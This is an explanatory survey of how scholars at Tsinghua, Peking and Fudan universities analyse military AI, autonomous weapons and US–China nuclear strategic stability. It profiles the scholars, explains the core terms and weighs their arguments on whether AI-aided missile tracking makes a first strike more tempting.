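# Chinese university scholars on military AI, autonomous weapons and strategic stability

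## Who are these scholars, and what does a reader need to know first?

Since about 2019, scholars at Tsinghua and Peking universities in Beijing and Fudan University in Shanghai have written about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the danger of war between nuclear powers. Most of them specialize in international relations, and they focus mainly on China and the United States. Their subjects include nuclear deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation), the escalation of crises, weapons that pick their own targets, and arms control.

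China's nuclear position explains much of what worries these scholars. Its arsenal has long been far smaller than America's or Russia's, and its government has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. China has therefore always needed some of its weapons to survive an attack, as Su and Yuan (2023) point out in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. Both work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and their annotated survey is one of the few guides in English to the Chinese literature.

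The circle is fairly small, and civilians and soldiers mix in it. Nearly 30 people attended a forum on AI and international security at Tsinghua in January 2026. According to CISS (2026), the Tsinghua center that hosted it, they came from all three universities, several state research institutes and the National Defense University, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

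### The authors and their posts

Tsinghua has the largest group, at its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which opened on 7 November 2018. CISS describes itself as a think tank that offers policy suggestions to decision-makers. Its biography of its founding chair, Fu Ying, starts with the Foreign Ministry in 1978. According to the Paris Peace Forum, Fu became ambassador to Australia in 2004, ambassador to the United Kingdom in 2007 and vice foreign minister in 2009, then chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, from 2013 to 2018. Fu was then the committee's vice-chair until 2023, so the founding chair of CISS was a sitting legislator during the center's first years.

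Two of the center's deputy directors matter most for this subject. Xiao Qian is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and hosts many of the center's events and broadcasts on AI. Chen Qi is a professor in the Department of International Relations. In 2019, Chen and Zhu Rongsheng wrote one of the earlier Tsinghua papers on whether AI endangers international security.

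Zhu has written more on military AI than most people at CISS. Zhu was an assistant research fellow there in 2021, an invited expert in 2023 and a non-resident fellow by April 2024. Zhou Bo, a senior fellow, is a retired PLA senior colonel. According to the Toda Peace Institute's profile, Zhou once worked in the Defense Ministry's Foreign Affairs Office.

Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, differs somewhat from this group. Li's subject is nuclear arms control in general, and AI became part of it late. According to CISS's profile, Li is a physicist who used to direct the arms control division at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, lists Li as a former senior fellow.

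The main author at Peking University is Qi Haotian, an associate professor at the School of International Studies whose courses include game theory and military science. According to Qi's university profile, Qi's recent work focuses on the military use of new technologies and its effect on strategic stability. Qi is also a senior research fellow at the university's Institute of International and Strategic Studies.

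Two of these scholars are at Fudan University. Cai Cuihong, a professor at its Center for American Studies, earned two degrees in biophysics and then a doctorate in international relations. Cai studied the politics of the internet for about twenty years before turning to AI, and is now also deputy director of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, according to the interview introduction in the Asia Experts Forum's *AI and New Geopolitics*.

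Jiang Tianjiao has a doctorate from Fudan but was teaching at Shanghai International Studies University when Saalman (2019) published essays by Cai, Jiang and eleven others in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Jiang has since returned to Fudan as an associate professor at its Development Institute, so the 2025 and 2026 papers are Fudan work, but the 2019 chapter is not.

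### Where they publish, and who reads it

The same person may write quite differently for a Chinese journal and for a foreign institute. Jiang is a good test case. Jiang and Ding Yi, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, wrote *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) in Chinese for the Shanghai journal *Global Review*. In the abstract, they first advise China to strengthen its own ability to fight AI-enabled wars, then turn to global rules and cooperation with Washington.

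A year later Jiang wrote *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* in English for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts from across the region. All eight of its recommendations concern things Beijing and Washington could do together. The earlier Chinese text calls for cooperation too, but it also advises arming, which anyone who read only the English brief would miss.

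These scholars write in Chinese academic journals for colleagues and officials at home, usually at length and with a closing passage on what China should do. The journals include *Global Review* and the *Journal of International Security Studies*, which published Cai's most cited contribution to this debate, a 2022 article with Dai Liting. Peking University's *The Journal of International Studies* (国际政治研究) also publishes work by Fudan scholars, including a 2025 article by Cai on global AI governance.

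Peking University publishes *China International Strategy Review* in English for readers abroad. *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability* (Qi, 2021) appeared there, so the university's institute was publishing its own senior fellow. This is fairly common in China and elsewhere, but it is a reason not to treat the journal as an outside check on the argument.

CISS publishes a numbered series of short reports in Chinese. The 25th, Zhu (2021), *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, covers the dangers of military AI and what China and the United States might do about them. The ten-page report draws on the center's unofficial talks with American experts and ends with three suggestions for policymakers. The 35th, Zhu and Su (2023), *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, acknowledges a grant from the National Social Science Fund, the state's main source of money for such research. Su was an undergraduate in civil engineering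 at another university, so the series is open to quite junior writers.

Shorter English pieces reach foreign readers more directly. Qi (2026) published *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. An essay by Qi with the same title also appears in the CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* CISS also runs an English-language podcast, and a United Nations researcher was a guest on its July 2026 episode, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*.

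The Communist Party's own publications are at the other end. Fudan University's publication list for Cai includes a March 2025 article on the theory page of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, under a banner about studying Xi Jinping's thought, and a 2026 article on "digital hegemony" in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. These articles set out a line for a mass readership, so they are weak evidence of what Cai would argue in a seminar.

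Papers for foreign institutes show how Chinese scholars argue with people who disagree, but these papers are probably also the most carefully phrased. Saalman's volume, for example, grew out of a workshop that SIPRI ran in Beijing in September 2018 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Chinese, Japanese, South Korean, Russian and American authors revised their talks after hearing one another's objections.

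Some authors from other institutions come into the story because the three universities publish, cite or answer them:

- **Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS).** This think tank publishes *Global Review*. In 2021 it also issued a report with Carnegie on cyberattacks and nuclear command, which Jiang (2026) uses as a starting point. SIIS's Feng Shuai has reviewed Chinese research on AI and international relations.
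- **National University of Defense Technology.** This is a PLA university in Changsha. Liu Yangyue, an associate professor there in 2019, wrote an early Chinese article on arms control for autonomous weapons. Its authors work inside the military's own education system.
- **Shanghai Jiao Tong University.** Better known for engineering, it also has a school of international and public affairs, and so brings the two fields under one roof.
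- **Tongji University, also in Shanghai.** Lu Chuanying, a professor there, is a non-resident fellow of CISS and appears regularly in its publications.

### What the public record leaves out

None of this literature draws openly on classified material. These scholars mostly rely on Western publications for facts about weapons, and Zhu's 2021 report largely cites American think tanks, journals and newspapers. They say very little about the PLA's own systems. Su and Yuan found the same pattern across Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command, which, they write, "remain[s] focused on its competitors". A Chinese article on the dangers of automated early warning is therefore usually about American early warning, and a reader can infer nothing about the Chinese equivalent from its omission.

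Foreign research does not fill the gap. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a Georgetown University study, Bresnick (2024) warns that it is hard to tell from outside how far either military has got with AI. On the Chinese side, Jiang similarly complains that there is too little unclassified analysis of how AI links space, cyber and nuclear systems, and calls for more research on what armed forces actually use.

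The advice scholars give officials privately also rarely reaches print, so outsiders can't tell whether it matches their articles or whether officials took any notice. CISS exists partly to give such advice. Fudan University's English page for Cai describes its Institute of International Studies as a "Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies" of the Foreign Ministry for 2025–2027. It would be a mistake to read these scholars as government spokespeople, or to forget that some of their readers are officials.

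No survey of this writing can be complete. Su and Yuan call their own review "not exhaustive" and complain of a "paucity of open-source materials". They quote about thirty Chinese works, but only a handful come from Tsinghua, Peking or Fudan, and many of the rest are by engineers and military analysts writing in defence-technology journals. The "consensus" they report among Chinese experts is therefore that of a wider and rather different group than the university scholars covered here.

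### The basic terms

The strategic vocabulary is easier to follow with one invented example. Country A has 1,000 nuclear missiles and country B has 100.

A **first strike** is an attack by A on B's missiles before B has fired any. A **second strike** is B's retaliation with the missiles that survive. If B has 100 missiles and A can destroy each with a probability of 90 percent, B keeps 10 on average. If better surveillance raises the probability to 98 percent, B keeps two, and A's missile defences might stop both. If A has 1,000 missiles, and B had the same 98 percent chance against each and enough weapons to aim at all of them, A would still keep 20, enough to devastate B. This is why scholars in a country with a smaller arsenal pay such close attention to anything that helps an enemy find missiles.

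**Strategic stability** is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or to race to build more weapons. Some Chinese scholars widen it to take in trade and political trust. Ding and Jiang divide it in the way most Western strategists do:

- **Crisis stability** concerns the temptation to strike first during a crisis. Suppose warships of A and B collide, and B's leaders come to fear that A will destroy their missiles within hours. They then have a reason to fire at once. A's leaders can guess as much, which gives them a reason to move sooner still.
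- **Arms-race stability** concerns the temptation to build in peacetime. B learns that A's satellites can follow its mobile launchers and orders 200 more missiles; A orders more interceptors in reply. Nobody is about to attack, but both have spent heavily and feel no safer.

**No first use** is China's declared policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons. If B followed this policy and A sank B's whole fleet with ordinary torpedoes, B still would not reply with nuclear weapons. B's nuclear deterrent would therefore consist entirely of its second strike.

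**Launch on warning** means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. Suppose country B's radar shows 50 missiles twenty minutes away, and B launches before its own missiles can be destroyed on the ground. A government with a no-first-use policy might argue that this launch is consistent with the policy, because the enemy has already fired. But if the radar was wrong, B has started a nuclear war.

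**NC3**, short for nuclear command, control and communications, covers the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack and carry out nuclear orders. In B's case, it includes the radar, the officers who check its reading, the line to the national leader and the order to the missile crews. Many of these parts also serve non-nuclear forces, which strategists call **entanglement**. Jiang's example is a cyberattack on satellite ground stations that ends up compromising nuclear command.

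The **observe-orient-decide-act cycle**, or OODA loop, is an American description of how a fighter responds to an opponent. For example, a ship's crew detects a drone, works out whether it is hostile, decides whether to shoot, and shoots. Zhu cites two American authors who expect AI to reduce the human part of this cycle to almost nothing. A hurried crew may also accept the software's label of "hostile" without checking it, an error psychologists call **automation bias**.

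**LAWS** are lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. A drone that circles an area and dives on any vehicle matching a stored radar signature would qualify, but not one whose operator picks the vehicle on a screen. Governments disagree about exactly which weapons count as LAWS, and about how much control humans must keep over a weapon whether or not it counts.

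The main forum for that dispute is the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (**CCW**), under which states have banned blinding lasers. In December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI at the convention's review conference. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

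## What do they mean by strategic stability, and where does AI enter?

Ding and Jiang use "strategic stability" in the sense defined above, but many Chinese scholars use it much more broadly. The definition largely determines which effects of AI are relevant. Under the narrow definition, military software matters if it changes what a nuclear power would do with its missiles. Under the broad one, AI's effects on trade, diplomacy and national prestige matter too.

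### Three ways of studying it

Ding and Jiang begin their 2025 article by sorting earlier research into three approaches, a classification they take from Cai and Dai's *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability* (2022).

The classical approach focuses on nuclear forces. It comes from American Cold War writers such as Thomas Schelling, who studied how to keep Washington and Moscow from striking first. Chinese scholars who follow it often take one weapon system, such as American missile defence, and ask whether China could still retaliate. Ding and Jiang criticise this work for paying too little attention to new technology.

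The military approach adds non-nuclear weapons, chiefly space weapons, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles (very fast missiles that can manoeuvre in flight). Ding and Jiang doubt that these rival the nuclear balance in importance. They write that such weapons may change how wars look, but that their political and psychological effect is much smaller than that of nuclear weapons and they do not create a similar balance of deterrence. Their source for this is a 2009 study of cyberwar by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which is weak support for a claim that also covers space and hypersonic weapons.

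The composite approach includes economic interdependence, exchanges between the two peoples, political trust, crisis management and the international environment. Ding and Jiang find this framework loose. They also point out that nearly every composite study still includes nuclear weapons, and infer that these remain the core of strategic stability. The inference is weak, because any sensible list of what keeps two nuclear powers at peace would include their nuclear weapons, and that doesn't show the other factors are dispensable.

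Ding and Jiang choose the classical approach and add AI to it as a new variable. They apply the approach more broadly than the label suggests. They ask whether American drones, fighter jets, tanker aircraft and data networks, most of which belong to conventional forces, would each make a nuclear strike or an arms race more likely.

### Li Bin's two schools

*Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings essay, divides the field into two schools. Its author is evidently the Tsinghua physicist Li Bin, since it places "myself" among the technical experts of one school and cites Li's 2006 textbook on arms control at that point.

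The school Li calls holistic treats strategic stability as the overall stability of relations between countries, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li's example is Men Honghua, a professor at Tongji University. Li belongs to the other school, the reductionist one, which uses the term as Ding and Jiang do. Li says this is what the theory originally meant.

The reductionists focus on avoiding two outcomes, nuclear war and a nuclear arms race, but they are fairly open about what might cause them. Li's own essay discusses missile defence, hunting submarines, cyberattacks, satellites and AI. The holistic school counts a wider range of outcomes as instability, which could include a trade war even if neither side's military was thinking about missiles.

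Ding and Jiang's military approach mostly adds causes, which a classical scholar can accept without changing the definition of strategic stability. Their composite approach changes the definition, so the real disagreement is between it and the other two.

Individual scholars do not always hold to one view. Li names Lu Yin, a military scholar, as a fellow reductionist, but Ding and Jiang cite a 2017 article by Lu as an example of composite thinking.

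According to Li, the holistic view has wide influence among international relations academics and foreign policy practitioners. The reductionists have less influence in universities but often take part in the nuclear dialogues. Li suspects that the holistic view is why Chinese participants often put general topics on the agendas for those dialogues. When an American wants to discuss missile silos and they talk about the overall relationship instead, they may be applying the holistic view rather than avoiding the subject.

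Official language also supports the holistic school. In June 2016 the presidents of China and Russia issued a joint statement objecting to the habit of treating strategic stability as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discuss Chinese strategy toward the United States in a *Global Review* article, *特朗普2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*. Its keywords include a "constructive strategic stability relationship" between the two countries, and it covers the whole relationship, including trade and diplomacy.

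### Cai's five paths

Cai is the main advocate of the composite view at the three universities. Cai's 2022 article with Dai models the paths by which AI affects composite stability. Cai had already listed five such paths in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, a chapter in the 2019 SIPRI volume whose argument is easier for a foreign reader to follow. Saalman translated the chapter from Chinese, using "complex" where the 2022 title has "composite".

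Cai starts from the 1990 Soviet–American joint statement, which supplied the usual definition of strategic stability. He argues that this definition no longer fits, because deterrence now works across space, cyberspace and conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, and more countries can upset the balance.

Cai then distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of the term, a distinction borrowed from Russian experts. Cai's narrow sense requires the two sides' military strength to be "roughly equal", while Li's does not. China has never had as many nuclear weapons as the United States, so by Cai's narrow definition the two countries have never been stable. Li thinks they could be stable with very unequal arsenals if Washington accepted that some Chinese missiles would always survive and stopped trying to prevent it. Two Chinese scholars who both refer to strategic stability in the "narrow" sense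 may therefore disagree about whether China needs to catch up.

Cai says AI can affect strategic stability only if three conditions are met. First, the existing balance must be open to change, as Cai thinks it has been since the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Second, governments must have faith in technology and fear being overtaken. Third, strategic stability must depend on more than nuclear weapons. Cai lists other factors that now matter, including energy, regional conflicts, economic dependence and AI itself.

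That last condition is partly circular. If AI is one of the things that make up strategic stability, then it affects strategic stability by definition, and no event could show otherwise. Cai's argument therefore has to rely on the paths to show that AI has an effect.

| Path | What AI does | Cai's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Improves surveillance, early warning, missile defence and command | Mixed. Better warning may prevent a mistaken launch; better surveillance may expose an enemy's missiles. |
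| Conventional forces | Improves battlefield information, command and unmanned weapons | Mixed. Both sides see more and may trust each other more, but the stronger army pulls further ahead. |
| National strength | Changes industry, research and public services | Mixed. The leader may take everything, but latecomers catch up faster than they used to. |
| Behaviour in a conflict | Blurs conventional and nuclear war, makes force cheaper to use and obscures intentions | Harmful |
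| Anxiety | Makes governments fear falling behind, losing status or living under rules that others wrote | Harmful |

The entries on nuclear weapons come largely from two foreign speakers, Nishida Michiru and Petr Topychkanov, at the Beijing workshop behind the SIPRI volume. Cai departs furthest from the classical approach on how AI affects stability through national strength. Cai writes that when Britain began the First Opium War in 1839, China was an agricultural society, decades or more behind Britain in technology. With smartphones and cashless payment, by contrast, developing countries can follow within a year or two. Cai expects this quick catching-up to make the world more even, and so more stable.

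A classical strategist would ask why catching up should help stability, since two countries that draw level in payment apps have not changed what either could do to the other's missiles. Even if catching up reduces the leader's advantage, it may also frighten the leader, which is Cai's fifth path, anxiety. The two paths start from the same fact but have opposite effects on stability, and the essay gives no rule for deciding which is stronger.

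Cai goes through the applications of AI one by one, marks each as good or bad for stability, and concludes that AI's impact "may be negative in most cases". But such a tally is a poor measure of the danger of war, because a better translation tool and a better missile tracker would each count once, even though one application could outweigh all the others.

Some parts of the essay have held up better, such as Cai's 2019 suggestion that a technologically advanced, medium-sized country might gain most from autonomous cyberweapons. In *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, Cai and Zhang (2025) studied such countries in full, classifying them by their technological base and by how they position themselves among the great powers. Someone working from a theory about two nuclear arsenals would have had little reason to study them.

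### Is AI a "second nuclear weapon"?

Cai's essay opens by saying that people have called AI and unmanned vehicles the "second nuclear weapon". The source for the phrase is a secondhand report in *Reference News*, a Chinese newspaper, of what Japanese media had said about Japan's own plans. Cai nonetheless repeats it in the conclusion, writing that "AI as a 'second nuclear weapon'" has "a feasible basis" for affecting strategic stability.

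The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons works best for the politics of acquiring the technology. Cai compares present fears with those of the 1940s and 1950s, when Washington and Moscow each had reason to think the other might pull ahead. Nuclear weapons were a mark of great-power status, and Cai expects AI to become one too. That is plausible, but battleships were also a mark of great-power status, so the similarity is not specific to nuclear weapons.

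AI could weaken the stability that nuclear weapons created, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In Cai's account, the side with better AI could judge how much damage a nuclear reply would do and would have more options, while the other side's threat to retaliate would become less believable. Cai also concedes that "in an era of weak AI" the technology deters effectively only when combined with nuclear weapons. This implies that stronger systems might deter by themselves, but Cai doesn't explain how.

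In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), published in Peking University's *Journal of International Studies*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University object generally to comparing AI with nuclear technology. They argue that treating both as "disruptive technology" overlooks how differently they work, and that casting China and the United States as the Cold War superpowers ignores everyone else.

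Cai's essay makes the Cold War mistake only in places, and it is better than its opening slogan. Cai begins by saying that the world may already have entered "a new cold war, this time driven by AI", but later blames Cold War thinking for much of the trouble and insists that many countries now matter. The charge that the essay overlooks how the technologies work is harder to rebut, because Cai's five paths show AI entering through surveillance, industry, command systems and fear, and nuclear weapons never spread through a country in that way.

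Cai also cites a 2018 RAND report to say that by 2040 AI is "likely" to break down the nuclear balance, but a few pages later the essay says only that AI "may" overturn the basis of nuclear deterrence by then. The forecast deserves caution because the date is an expert guess, and the RAND report grew out of three workshops in May and June 2017, before most of the AI now in use existed.

### One missile-finder, judged twice

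Suppose that country A's better surveillance in the earlier example is an AI tool that searches satellite images for country B's truck-mounted missiles. As before, it cuts the number of missiles that would survive an attack from ten to two.

A classical analyst can predict the effects of this quite precisely. With only 2 percent of its missiles escaping, B would need 500 to have ten survivors again. If B can't afford 400 more, it can move its missiles more often, build decoys, put more of them on submarines or prepare to launch on warning. In a crisis, B would have more reason to fire early. Ding and Jiang make this kind of argument about American surveillance and China's launch sites and submarines. Observers can later check these predictions by counting B's missiles and watching how it keeps them. If B has done none of these things after ten years, either the theory is wrong or B never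 believed that the tool worked.

A composite analyst would also ask whether A told B about the tool, whether the two countries trade heavily, and whether their leaders answer the telephone in a crisis. According to Cai, better missile tracking makes each side more transparent to the other in ordinary times and may build trust. In a crisis it may raise tension, and if someone hacks the system or it malfunctions, nuclear war becomes much more likely.

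Each of those judgements is reasonable, but nobody could tell whether the theory had failed. Suppose A and B trade heavily and an analyst calls their relationship stable. If B then builds 400 missiles, the analyst can reply that trust was lower than it looked, or that B would have built 800 without the trade. Cai's essay describes interdependence as one of the foundations of stability while warning that economic events "may also induce instability", so trade can be used to explain either outcome.

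Li's history of Chinese worries gives some rough evidence. American missile defence alarmed Chinese experts in the 1980s, in the late 1990s, and again when the Trump administration announced the Golden Dome system. Trade between the two countries grew enormously over much of that period, but the worry evidently persisted, as a classical analyst would expect. A composite analyst could still say that trade kept the worry from getting worse, and the record can't rule that out.

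The composite view could become testable if its supporters set the weight of each factor in advance. They might predict that a country responds less to a rival's new tracking system when the two trade more, and then compare many pairs of rivals. The 2019 essay offers no weights. Cai's *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (2026) goes somewhat further by naming what is supposed to restrain conflict. The "trap" is the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Cai argues that AI sharpens the contest between China and the United States, but that linked supply chains, shared dangers and cross-border communities of engineers make outright confrontation unlikely. Researchers could at least check this claim against what happens as some of those links break.

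The classical view is also incomplete, because it counts only surviving missiles and has to assume from the start which countries are enemies. An American tool that hunts for Chinese submarines might help to find British or French ones too, and the calculation of how many missiles would survive would be much the same in each case. Yet Britain and France don't arm themselves against the United States, because their political relations with it are different from China's.

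Ding and Jiang bring back some of the politics. Following Li's textbook, they argue that governments arm in response to the threat they feel, which may be larger than the threat they face, and that a country can calm a rival by showing that its intentions are defensive. Li's argument also depends on politics, since the stability of an unequal nuclear relationship rests on whether the United States decides to live with the possibility of Chinese retaliation. Both accounts still define the outcome narrowly, so trust matters only as far as it changes what somebody does with nuclear weapons. This seems the better way to account for trust, at least when judging a particular military tool.

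Scholars who agree on nuclear stability as the standard still disagree about AI. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes warfare, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) are far less worried than Ding and Jiang. Wang teaches at Peking University and Jia was at China Foreign Affairs University. They argue that AI makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, helps forces fight as loose networks that are harder to destroy, and speeds up the observe-orient-decide-act cycle. They write that these changes strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence but don't affect strategic stability based on nuclear deterrence.

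That can be true only while AI doesn't help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear missiles. Ding and Jiang think it may well do so. The two pairs of scholars disagree about how much AI can threaten hidden missiles, and evidence about satellites, sensors and trucks could settle the question.

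## Do they think AI makes a nuclear first strike more tempting?

Ding and Jiang argue that American military AI gives Washington more reason to attack China's nuclear forces before China can use them. Jia and Wang disagree because they doubt that AI can expose hidden missiles.

### How AI might help the attacker

Ding and Jiang argue that AI increases what the United States would gain from striking first in three ways. It improves the weapons and aircraft used in the attack, through faster decisions, better guidance and longer flights. AI-aided surveillance may make China's launch bases and missile submarines easier to find and destroy, leaving China with less to fire back. AI also strengthens US defences against China's retaliation.

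They say these changes together tilt the balance between attack and defence toward the United States. To support their claim that this raises the danger of nuclear war, they cite a 1998 article in which the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that war is likelier when attacking is easy. Jia and Wang had already dismissed that theory in a footnote as out of date in the information age.

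The evidence for the three links varies a good deal in quality:

| Claim | What Ding and Jiang cite | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves delivery | A drone tanker refuelling a navy fighter in 2021; the US air force secretary's 2024 flight in an AI-controlled F-16; new electronics for the W88 warhead | Documented events; their value in a nuclear strike is projection |
| An unpiloted B-21 bomber might drop nuclear weapons | A 2023 magazine article on piloted and unpiloted versions | Projection |
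| AI finds mobile launchers | A 2015 study of American intelligence by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green; a 2018 Reuters story | Research that predates current AI; press report |
| AI finds submarines | A 2021 story in *The Times* of London about exercises in predicting enemy movements | Press report |
| AI strengthens missile defence | 2021 articles on the Missile Defense Agency's plans and on Pathfinder, software that analyses data from northern radars | Documented for tracking small drones; projection for the rest |

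The argument depends mostly on its claim about surveillance, but the sentence that makes this claim has no footnote. The support comes from earlier in the article, mainly from the Reuters story *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles*. According to the copy reposted by DSIAC, a US Defense Department information service, the program aimed in part to track mobile launchers "in North Korea and elsewhere", and few details were public. Ding and Jiang can therefore show that the Pentagon was working on the problem in 2018, but not that it had solved it, let alone against China.

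The argument is weakest on delivery. A drone tanker lets fighters fly further, but a first strike has to hit launchers before they leave. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), two American specialists, point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that cruise missiles would take hours to reach strategic targets inside China. The United States decided against an unpiloted nuclear option for the B-21 bomber, according to Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

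The W88 upgrade matters to a first strike because it lets the warhead detonate at a more precise moment. But the headlines of the two sources that Ding and Jiang cite for it mention sensors and redesigned "brains", and an electronic fuze need not involve AI. American accuracy is already a serious problem for China. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, a Washington think tank, not Tsinghua's CISS), reruns a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. In its results, none of China's missile silos would survive an accurate American nuclear strike today. Private researchers found those silos on commercial satellite images, so locating them takes no secret AI program.

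Ding and Jiang say that AI will help American bombers survive in contested airspace, but they don't ask whether it could help Chinese launchers survive too.

### What better tracking does to the numbers

Ding and Jiang give no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose country B has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker's defences stop half of what B fires. If an attack destroys 60 percent of the launchers, 40 remain and 20 warheads arrive. If better tracking raises the share destroyed to 90 percent, 10 remain and 5 warheads arrive.

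The rule is: warheads that arrive = launchers × share that survives × share that defences miss. It also gives the number of launchers B would need for 20 warheads to arrive:

| Launchers destroyed | Left out of 100 | Warheads that arrive | Launchers needed for 20 to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 5 | 400 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 0.5 on average | 4,000 |

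Going from 60 to 90 percent costs B three-quarters of its retaliation, and building its way back would take 300 more launchers.

Five warheads could destroy five cities, so whether that is few enough to tempt anybody is a political question. An attacker who wanted no warheads to arrive would need much better odds. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance of that in the 90 percent case is about 0.6 percent (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times). For an even chance, the attack would have to destroy 98.6 percent of the launchers. Real failures wouldn't be independent, though, because B could save dozens of launchers at once by fooling one tracking program.

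The assumption that defences would stop half is also too simple. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Against 40 single warheads without decoys, they would let about 17 through. Against 10, the defenders could fire four or five interceptors at each warhead, and on average fewer than one would get through. A small defence therefore becomes far more useful once the attack has destroyed most of the launchers. This is the best reason to consider Ding and Jiang's links together, although they don't say so.

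### Can anyone track the launchers?

Jia and Wang mainly object that AI can't overcome physical limits. It can only interpret the signals that sensors collect, so better software won't help if a radar or satellite can't see a missile. They add that scarce data and deliberate deception make tracking harder. Drones couldn't find and destroy every launcher hidden in mountain caves deep inside a large country, and a drone with a conventional warhead couldn't break open a hardened silo.

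Fetter and Sankaran write that satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur together over land about 30 percent of the time on average. Using 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that cameras in orbit could have seen all four at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and they have become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. ICEYE, a Finnish company, now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. They survey far less ground than the big ones, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. Jia and Wang's confidence in 2020 that sensors would remain limited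 has held up less well than the rest of their argument.

Software must still pick out the right trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in a vehicle disguised as an ordinary goods truck. Even with the sharpest satellite pictures, nobody could have told it from hundreds of thousands of others. AI can help hide missiles too, and Fetter and Sankaran suggest using it to generate fake radio traffic, with hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. China could also save its best deception methods for a war, so an American general could never be sure that a tracking program that worked in peacetime would still work.

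The attacker then has to hit a moving target, since a launcher can drive a long way in the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range missile takes to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying one launcher could take up to a dozen nuclear warheads if it must stay on a single road, and several dozen if it can choose between roads. At a dozen each, 100 launchers would use up 1,200 warheads. Jia and Wang cite a count of about 1,750 deployed US warheads in 2019, and CSIS assumes that the United States would keep half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. Sending missiles new coordinates in flight would save warheads, but the United States has avoided equipping its nuclear missiles to receive them for fear that an enemy would interfere.

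All of this concerns launchers that have already left their garrisons. According to CSIS, very few Chinese mobile missiles would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. Even on high alert in the 2030s, with a much larger force, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would remain. An attacker may therefore only need to notice that launchers are about to move, rather than follow them around the country. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this ability could open "perceived windows of opportunity for preemptive attack". This danger illustrates Ding and Jiang's fear better than their own examples do, although China could reduce it by keeping more launchers on the road.

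The recent wars with Iran provide some practical evidence. After years of intelligence work, Israel claimed in 2025 to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the force, as CSIS notes. More than a month into the much longer US-Israeli campaign of 2026, American intelligence still counted about half of Iran's launchers as intact, according to a CNN report relayed by the Israeli news site Ynetnews. Israeli officials thought 25 percent still worked, not counting buried ones.

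Iranian crews had some success firing and then moving, sources told reporters in a story carried by KQ2, an American television station. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist, called eliminating Iran's stockpile and launchers "maddeningly difficult" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that by May Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. *Missing Intelligence*, from the London defence institute RUSI, cites reports that Iran could field up to 70 percent of its prewar mobile launchers.

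Iran is a much smaller country than China, and the attackers had weeks to look, while a nuclear first strike would have to succeed within an hour or so. On the other hand, Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, and a military hunting nuclear ones would prepare harder. Long and Green made much the same objection to drawing lessons from the American search for Iraqi launchers in 1991. The campaign is fair evidence that launchers are hard to destroy, but weaker evidence about AI, because outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to the search.

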